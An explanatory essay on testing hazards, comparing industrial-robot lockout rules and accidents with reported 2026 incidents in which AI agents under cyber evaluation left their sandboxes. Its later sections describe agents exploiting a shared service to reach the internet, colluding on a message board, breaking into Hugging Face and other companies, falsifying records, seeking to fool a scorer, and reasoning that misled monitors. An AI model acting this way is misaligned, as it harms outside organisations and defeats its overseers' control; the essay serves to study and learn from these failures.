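People who go inside the guards to repair a robot need it to stay off. The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy, according to OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019). The worker shuts the machine down, disconnects its energy supply and locks the disconnecting switch. A tag on the lock names the worker, and only that worker may remove them. The worker then releases or blocks any remaining energy, which a robot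 may store in springs, capacitors or pressurised cylinders.

Before starting work, the worker must verify that the machine has no power, usually by trying to start it and, for electrical work, by measuring the voltage. This check catches a lock on the wrong switch or a forgotten second power supply. It is especially important with robots because a stopped arm may still have power.

A Korean accident report, *재해사례연구 기계분야*, describes a worker's death in April 2002 that happened without lockout. A robot that moved parts between presses had stopped, and the worker went between two of the presses to check a sensor. The robot suddenly moved and struck his head. Nobody had cut the main power, and there was no fence or interlocked entrance. The report recommends all three measures.

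More recent cases show the same failure. In January 2025, a robot arm at a food-packaging manufacturer in Queensland reactivated and knocked over a worker, breaking three of the worker's ribs. The company had no procedure for isolating the machine from its power supply, according to OWHSP (2026), the state's work safety prosecutor.

### The exception for tests

Lockout cannot cover all of a repair or test. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, estimates that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need power at some point. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who has to run the engine with the bonnet open to find a fault. Patrick Davison of the Robotic Industries Association points out that nobody can program a robot that is switched off (both quoted in Anandan, 2015, *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*).

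The lockout rule therefore lets workers restore power temporarily to test a machine or move it into position. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool* lists five steps, which workers must take in order:

1. Clear tools and materials from the machine.
2. Remove employees from the area around it.
3. Take off the locks and tags.
4. Turn on the power and carry out the test or move the machine.
5. Turn everything off again and reapply the lockout before continuing the repair.

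The compliance publisher J. J. Keller explains that the exception lasts only while the task needs power, and that the employer must still protect workers from the machine during that time. For example, a technician who has replaced a sensor may restore power to test it, but may not leave the power on while tightening its bracket.

The order of the steps matters because people leave before the locks come off. Between the third step and the fifth, no lock prevents the machine from moving, so safety depends on everyone having left and nobody returning. During this time, workers do not yet know whether the repair has worked.

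A death at a food factory in Goseong, the same Korean county, shows how the second step can fail when people are told to leave but nobody checks that they have gone. On 21 September 2026, workers were testing how a robot stacked export products on pallets when it developed a problem. They stopped the robot, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave. A contractor's employee was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, and nobody noticed him before the restart. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later, according to 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*.

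The fifth step is just as easy to miss. In March 2018 a 63-year-old American worker adjusted a sensor in a group of three robots, then asked the operator to restart them to confirm the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident and entered during the third. A robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a metal probe. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* does not explain why the worker went in. After two normal cycles, the worker may have thought the test was over, even though the robots were still running.

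A test can also reveal a fault that tempts someone to intervene at once. In August 2005, workers at a Korean car factory were trying out new automatic equipment that fed steel sheets into a press. A sheet landed out of place, and a worker tried to straighten it while the press was running. The press closed on the worker. Someone had disabled its protective device, according to the accident report *프레스가동중수정작업하다금형에협착*. The press was not a robot, but this is a clear example of a death during the trial of a new system.

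Repeated tests make the rule harder to follow. If a technician needs ten attempts to find a fault and adjusts the machine by hand after each one, the rule requires ten rounds of clearing the area, unlocking, testing and locking out again. Leaving the power on between attempts saves time and usually causes no injury, so it can easily become a habit.

### Working beside a live robot

The five steps do not help when the task requires someone to stand beside a moving arm, as programming often does. In that case, OSHA's guidance for robots calls for the worker to switch the robot to manual mode, in which it moves slowly and only under direct control.

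OSHA's limit of 250 millimetres per second is based on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. At this speed, an arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre. The figure began more as a convention than a measured safety threshold. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues wrote that no experiment had established what speed was slow enough, and they called for research on how quickly people recognise and react to an unexpected movement.

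A slow robot can still crush someone. The robot in Michigan had stalled but was still pressing on the man's chest when rescuers arrived. OSHA therefore also asks for enough clearance around the arm for a person to move out of the way. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction, and one American manufacturer had already developed such a system.

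When a startled programmer lets go of the enabling switch or clenches it, the switch stops the robot and any other machines connected to it. But it protects bystanders less well than the person holding it, because a programmer who does not see a colleague on the far side of the arm has no reason to let go.

### Control over restarting

A person inside the fence also needs to be sure that nobody else can start the robot. The principle for robots is "single point of control", which OSHA defines as only one control being able to start the robot's movement, with no other able to override it. For example, the start button on the main panel should not work while a programmer holds the hand-held control.

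Lockout achieves the same result with locks. If everyone who goes in attaches their own lock, nobody can restore the power until the last person has come out and removed theirs. This is safer than relying on a supervisor to remember how many people are inside.

Accidents of this kind go back to the early years of industrial robots. Sanderson and colleagues describe a Japanese worker who started a welding robot without realising that a co-worker was still within its reach. The robot pushed the co-worker into a fixture and killed him. In June 2023, according to Asia Business Daily, a robot arm killed a Korean woman who was cleaning the equipment when a co-worker accidentally started it.

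Control is harder to organise when several companies are involved. Both men who died in Goseong worked for outside companies. An outside technician may know the robot well but not know who else is working in the area, and the plant's own staff may not know what the technician has switched off or changed.

The US lockout rule requires the two employers to tell each other about their lockout procedures. The host must also make sure its own staff understand and follow the contractor's restrictions. *Lockout/Tagout*, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the US, requires contractors to follow their own lockout programmes, which must meet the OSHA rule. Contractors who need help from university staff must also follow the university's additional requirements. Even after exchanging procedures, the two companies still have to agree on who checks the area and who presses the start button.

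OSHA also expects the company that installs a new robot to assess the risks before the robot enters service and give the results to the plant. The installer should then test the robot on site, and the plant should verify those tests before the first start-up.

### Why people bypass the protections

Some workers bypass a safeguard because they cannot do the job with it in place. Taubitz investigated an injury at a car-parts supplier near Detroit, where an operator had to calibrate a gauge that needed electricity, but opening the gate cut all the power. A maintenance worker spent 40 minutes disabling the gate's interlock. The operator then went in, and the robot started and injured her, though not seriously. The plant's managers believed that nobody should ever defeat an interlock, but Taubitz concluded that the design was at fault. A separate power supply for the gauge would have let the operator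 work with the robot off.

Sensor checks like the one in Goseong may raise the same problem. The sensor needs power, but the arm doesn't always have to be able to move. If one switch powers both, the person checking the sensor has to work near a live arm.

Hurry is another reason. Doug Huston, a project manager at a company that builds robot systems, told Anandan that programmers often go in to make a quick correction because a production run is waiting. He also mentioned small jobs that tempt people to bypass safeguards, such as clearing tangled wire from a welding machine. The plant in Michigan ran 24 hours a day, and its employees had been working six and sometimes seven days a week. Sanderson and colleagues do not say this schedule contributed to the accident, and they also considered boredom and overconfidence as possible explanations.

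Familiarity probably played a part in Michigan, since the victim had gone inside before without harm. He had also nicknamed his robot "Robby", and the researchers wondered whether people who think of a robot as a teammate pay less attention to its dangers, though that is speculation based on one man. There is more direct evidence from the warehouse, where plastic strips triggered the alarms so often that clearing them had become routine, even though the manual required an emergency stop every time.

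Inexperience can be dangerous too. The Korean report on the 2002 death lists inspection by an unskilled worker among the causes. In Washington State, according to Claims Journal, a remote-controlled demolition robot crushed a worker's foot. Its operator had 23 years' experience in construction but was on only the fifth day of using the machine. Training is therefore necessary, but the man in Michigan died despite his long experience.

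These explanations come from accident reports and people in the industry, so, like the injury counts, they don't show how often workers do the same thing without getting hurt. Schoonover and colleagues recommend putting the manufacturer's safety requirements into written company procedures and checking that workers follow them. This might have helped in the warehouse, where a safe method existed, but it would have done little for the operator near Detroit, who couldn't calibrate the gauge with the interlock working. Testers are probably in her position more often than production workers are, because they more often need the power on while they work inside the guards.

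## OpenAI's July 2026 tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face

A factory can sometimes check a robot's sensor with the arm switched off. Evaluators who measure how well a model can hack can't remove the hazard this way, because the hazard is the ability they are measuring. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a hacking test on models without their usual filters. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face was not involved in the test and did not know about it.

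### ExploitGym and the models under test

The test was ExploitGym, which academic researchers designed with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 898 tasks based on real flaws in common software, including a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). In each task, the agent receives the program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must do more than crash the program. It must use the flaw to run commands that should be off limits, and retrieve a flag as proof. A second model reads the run's record to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

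Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in total, but it got 90 of them through flaws other than the assigned one. Occasionally an agent concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for new ones. The researchers warned that some tasks might be impossible, because they did not have a working solution for every task. Two months later, both the search for other routes and the impossible tasks contributed to the intrusion.

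Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters off. When they turned OpenAI's back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress toward an attack in the rest. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had also run ExploitGym without its filters, to estimate its models' "maximal cyber capabilities".

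The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard problems and to cooperate with other agents. Only a few employees used the research model. OpenAI at first called it a "pre-release" model, then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model. The research model did most of the damage, so the incident only partly fits the usual case of a developer testing a product before launch.

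### The sandbox and the shared service

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the sandbox was designed to give each run its own isolated environment, with a command line and other tools but no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a service made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and passed them on, so that the agents would never have to connect to outside systems themselves.

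But agents in separate sandboxes used the same copy of Artifactory, many with the same login, so the service connected the sandboxes to one another and, indirectly, to the internet. Agents used their existing access to leave messages for one another there. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to gain administrator control and reach the internet, and from there they entered other companies' systems. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" in July but acknowledged in August that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach shared services with their own connections.

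### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs appeared during training, weeks before the July tests. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet.

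Around that time an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident more than a month later, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. OpenAI says its responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

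OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that testers can easily dismiss signs of hacking during a hacking test, since those signs may look like evidence that the test is working. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI did pause a pre-release model, which had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

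The ExploitGym agents kept their access for another week, until their own traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage late on 4 July. Investigators then discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service, and they took it offline. Over the next two days OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

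These repairs closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, and rebuilding Artifactory could not undo what the model had learned. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service. Two days later, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them with the other agents. On the afternoon of 11 July, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

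Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active on its research network.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the most serious damage to OpenAI happened in those five and a half hours, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

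On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

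The intrusion began two weeks after the 27 June alert, and OpenAI took another nine days to connect the intrusion to its own test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That criticism is fair, but the monitoring detected the activity on 27 June, and people decided to let it continue. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

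### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record individual runs, including the model's written reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

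OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

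The history of missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. The account embarrasses the company, which makes the events it describes easier to believe. But OpenAI may have left out other warnings or never noticed them.

The outside report gives more detail about the agents. After the restart on 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them, and some ran for days. About 1,200, a small minority, communicated through the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

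Many did so even though they noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. The agents had been instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's technical report does not include these instructions.

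The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement said they wanted the test solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for answers online. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had a general way to produce the flags within four hours. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to check how they got each flag. According to METR, they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate.

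OpenAI had not included that second check in its version of the test. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack could not improve its score. The disagreement over motive matters because it affects which safeguards would have worked. If the agents had wanted only answers, keeping the answers out of reach might have removed the reason for the attack, but it would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer.

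METR's evidence also has weaknesses. Agents experimented with falsifying parts of their own records, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found several mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate.

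### Unsolved tasks, long runs and training

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

This does not mean that an unsolved task made any given agent 47 times as likely to cheat. Agents that get stuck have more time to find the board, since those that solve their task can submit the answer and finish. But the difference is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that agents rarely gave up and tried increasingly improper methods as they worked.

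A task that no model has solved may still be possible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that the assigned flaw cannot work in 30 to 40% of tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, well above 198. Both figures can be right if OpenAI's models captured some flags through other flaws, as GPT-5.5 did in the earlier study, and OpenAI counted these as correct answers.

OpenAI gave the agents varying amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its customers can use. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI allowed the extra reasoning to measure the models' full ability, but this also gave the agents more time to look for a way out.

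Training probably contributed too. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and so makes the behaviour that produced them more common. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model. Harmful forms of communication between agents also became more common, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. These findings come from OpenAI's own review, because the METR investigation did not cover training.

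### Monitoring and the hundredfold difference

OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the system mainly for agents that help its staff write code, and had not extended it to these tests. The company believes the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection methods using what it learned from the incident. Even then, an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly confirm that the alarm is false. This is one of several lasting changes it made to its test environments.

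After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. It compared the basic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer setup could make such attempts more than 100 times less frequent. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it describes the customer setup as that of ChatGPT in one place and of Codex, its coding product, in another.

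Even so, this comparison is more direct than any based on the robot records, because OpenAI kept the task the same and changed the conditions. If the result holds up, a run under test conditions can be more than 100 times as likely to go wrong in this way as one under customer conditions. The comparison doesn't measure total harm, which also depends on the number of runs. Customers run models far more often than testers do, though they seldom ask for attacks on software.

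The customer setup might not have prevented the intrusion either. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them. This calculation is rough, because the agents influenced one another and fewer of them might have achieved much less. But with tens of thousands of runs, even a rare behaviour is likely to appear at least once.

The instructions and supporting software produced the reduction without the filters that block hacking requests. Evaluators may therefore be able to keep some of the customer setup during capability tests, but they would first need to check whether that setup also lowers the models' scores.

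### Who was harmed

Hugging Face suffered the most serious damage of any outside organisation. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for cloud services and the company's internal messaging platform. They also copied some private data into public datasets.

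Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Its staff still had to work around the clock to contain the attack, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

The damage could have been worse. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, pointed out that the agents had run every destructive command to the cloud service only as a simulation. OpenAI's sandbox did not limit the damage, because the agents were already outside it.

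Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Filters therefore hindered the defenders, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked without the usual ones. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines.

The agents also affected other outsiders on a smaller scale. They took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, although Modal's own platform remained secure. They also stored files in a user's account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that agents had entered during the incident, including two in which they only read information.

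OpenAI itself lost control of part of its research network and of the 956 secrets, but it reports no effect on customer data or products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company delayed its Astra model while reviewing its safety practices and faces a state investigation.

This is mixed evidence for the claim that testers face the greatest danger. The testing organisation suffered serious damage, but there is no sign that the attack injured any of its evaluators. In one respect, Hugging Face was in a weaker position than OpenAI, because it could only defend itself once the agents had arrived, while OpenAI chose to run the test and could have stopped it on 27 June.

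### Stopping the agents

Before Hugging Face knew where the attack had come from, it closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI's main response began on 19 July. By the end of 20 July it had blocked ExploitGym completely, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off the test environment's outside connections. It then removed Artifactory from the environment. The company gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

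Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with that family of models, and it restricted access to the files needed to run them. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down.

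## Tests at the evaluator Irregular that were connected to the internet by mistake

The test environment at Irregular, an outside evaluator, had an internet connection that nobody knew about. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used it during tests to break into the systems of real organisations. They did not have to break out of the environment to get online, unlike the OpenAI agents that had to exploit flaws in a shared service.

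### A simulation with a live connection

Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients include all three developers, according to EDRM (2026). It builds simulated networks and runs capture-the-flag exercises on them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI was citing Irregular's evaluations in the documentation for several models, including GPT-5. Anthropic hires such companies partly because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

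For the tests that went wrong, Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional targets. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, but neither company knew. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

A simple check would have been to try opening a public website from inside the environment, much as a mechanic tries to start a machine after locking it out. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped expose the fault sooner. Each run that caused harm involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to notice.

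Telling the model that it was offline probably made matters worse. Hacking exercises often include realistic companies and websites, so a model that has been told this has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told that the internet was available.

### What Anthropic found in July

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified three incidents by 24 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of these organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

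Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, the same task and the same victim. The model had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name.

In its written reasoning, the model described the company's website and users as real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable from the test network. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic studied, it also deleted a user's account. It did not stop out of concern for the company in any of the four runs, and the attack in the studied run ended only when the company's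 server stopped responding.

Claude Mythos 5, which also exceeded its limits in AISI's tests, published malicious software on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python code. Early in the run, the model noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

PyPI removed the software within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 did not stop either, and its session ran out of time while it was preparing another malicious package.

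The remaining run involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally. The machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for its target, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and that nearby machines were targets for other contestants.

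In fact they belonged to unrelated organisations. The model broke into one organisation's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. It later recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was out of scope and ended its attack. None of the other models in the July review did this.

The direct damage in all three incidents was to outsiders. The separation between Anthropic's test machines and its sensitive systems worked, but it did not protect the companies at the other end of the internet connection.

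### A fourth incident and a wider search

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of test records that its automated search in July had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic described in a longer assessment in September. This was the earliest known break-in, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work because Anthropic had set up the surrounding software incorrectly. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run.

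In between, it kept looking for other ways to finish the task. It broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator control, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it consistently treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, except briefly, when it considered that they might be unrelated. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

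Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a reviewing model can be misled by the reasoning of the model it reviews. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it evidently was not misled in the same way there.

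### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's exercises. OpenAI reported that a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and that a model broke into the site and operated it using credentials the model had found. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

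OpenAI did not say which model was responsible. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI named that model only when describing AISI's separate tests.

In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar case had occurred. Its model was supposed to hack a fictional company but instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal systems, according to a summary in The News.

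In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. That name appears to come from The Information's sources, and Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* notes that Meta did not confirm it.

All three developers' models may have attacked the same company. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents left, though they could have come from parallel runs of the same model. None of the developers has named the company its model attacked.

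The total number of incidents is also unknown. In an August post, Irregular mentioned "a handful" of cases but gave no figure, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular argued that the cases were not really separate because they came from a single test scenario. But Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and only one involved a company with a matching name.

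To explain the matching name, Irregular blamed "human oversight", said the real web address was not widely known, and pointed out that someone can register an address after evaluators have designed a test. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that these explanations imply different causes and that Irregular had not said which applied. The cause matters because Irregular proposed to keep rechecking the names in its tests, which would help mainly if someone registered the address after the test was designed.

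Woodward also criticised Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, so the statement does not cover the companies their models attacked. Irregular said it had fixed the faults and planned to publish a white paper on safer testing.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

A case involving the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a similar cause but did much less harm. Frontier Security, an American company testing Moonshot's Kimi K3, provided the information. Moonshot declined to comment for 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026).

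Frontier Security had meant to keep Kimi K3 offline, but its settings still allowed connections to GitHub. The model found the connection, downloaded the test's public files and searched them for the answers. Like the models at Irregular, it used a route that the testers had left open by mistake, but it did not attack anyone. The main damage was that its test score became less useful.

The testers' dispute over blame resembles the one over Claude. Frontier Security had built the sandbox with AISI's free testing software. It described the open route as a leak in the sandbox and suggested that Kimi K3 lacked internal restraints. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called the claims inaccurate and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. A single test with an unintended route to the answers is weak evidence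 of how Kimi K3's restraint compares with that of other models.

### Six runs in 141,006

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000, or one in 23,500. Most evaluators would never see such an event if they ran a few hundred tests. But if *p* is the chance that a run causes harm and *n* is the number of runs, the chance of at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 4.3 per 100,000, this chance passes 50% after about 16,300 runs, fewer than an eighth of those that Anthropic searched.

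The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. These runs were not independent, because four of the six were attempts at the same task by the same model, with the same open connection and the same choice of name. Given that one of the four found the real company, the others were much more likely to find it than a randomly chosen run.

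A cautious alternative is to count the three incidents instead of the six runs, which halves the rate to about 2.1 per 100,000.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one harmful run, counting six runs | Chance of at least one incident, counting three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 88% |

Even the last column is only a rough guide. With only three incidents, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 6 per 100,000 because of chance alone. The risk also depends on how many different tasks evaluators use, not only on the number of runs. Repeating a properly isolated task 10,000 times may add almost no danger, while one new task with a badly chosen name may go wrong repeatedly.

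The 141,006 runs are also a poor denominator for estimating how dangerous an open connection is, because they include every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many took place in Irregular's faulty environment. If 5,000 did, to use an invented figure, the rate there would be 120 per 100,000, or 28 times the rate across all 141,006 runs.

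The fourth incident can't simply be added to the six runs, because it came from records outside the 141,006. Dividing all seven harmful runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give about 1.5 per 100 million. That would be a poor measure of how often hacking tests cause harm, since many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

### Operational failure or model failure

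In July Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend. Its models had been given false information about their surroundings and told to attack. They had kept to the assigned task, and the newest model had stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

By September, Anthropic gave more weight to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude *said* it believed.

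The new assessment relies largely on replays, in which researchers started a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, changed one piece of information and checked whether it still took the harmful action. Replays are imperfect because the model can see its own earlier misbehaviour and another model simulates some of the responses it receives. But they are better evidence of what caused the action than the model's own explanation.

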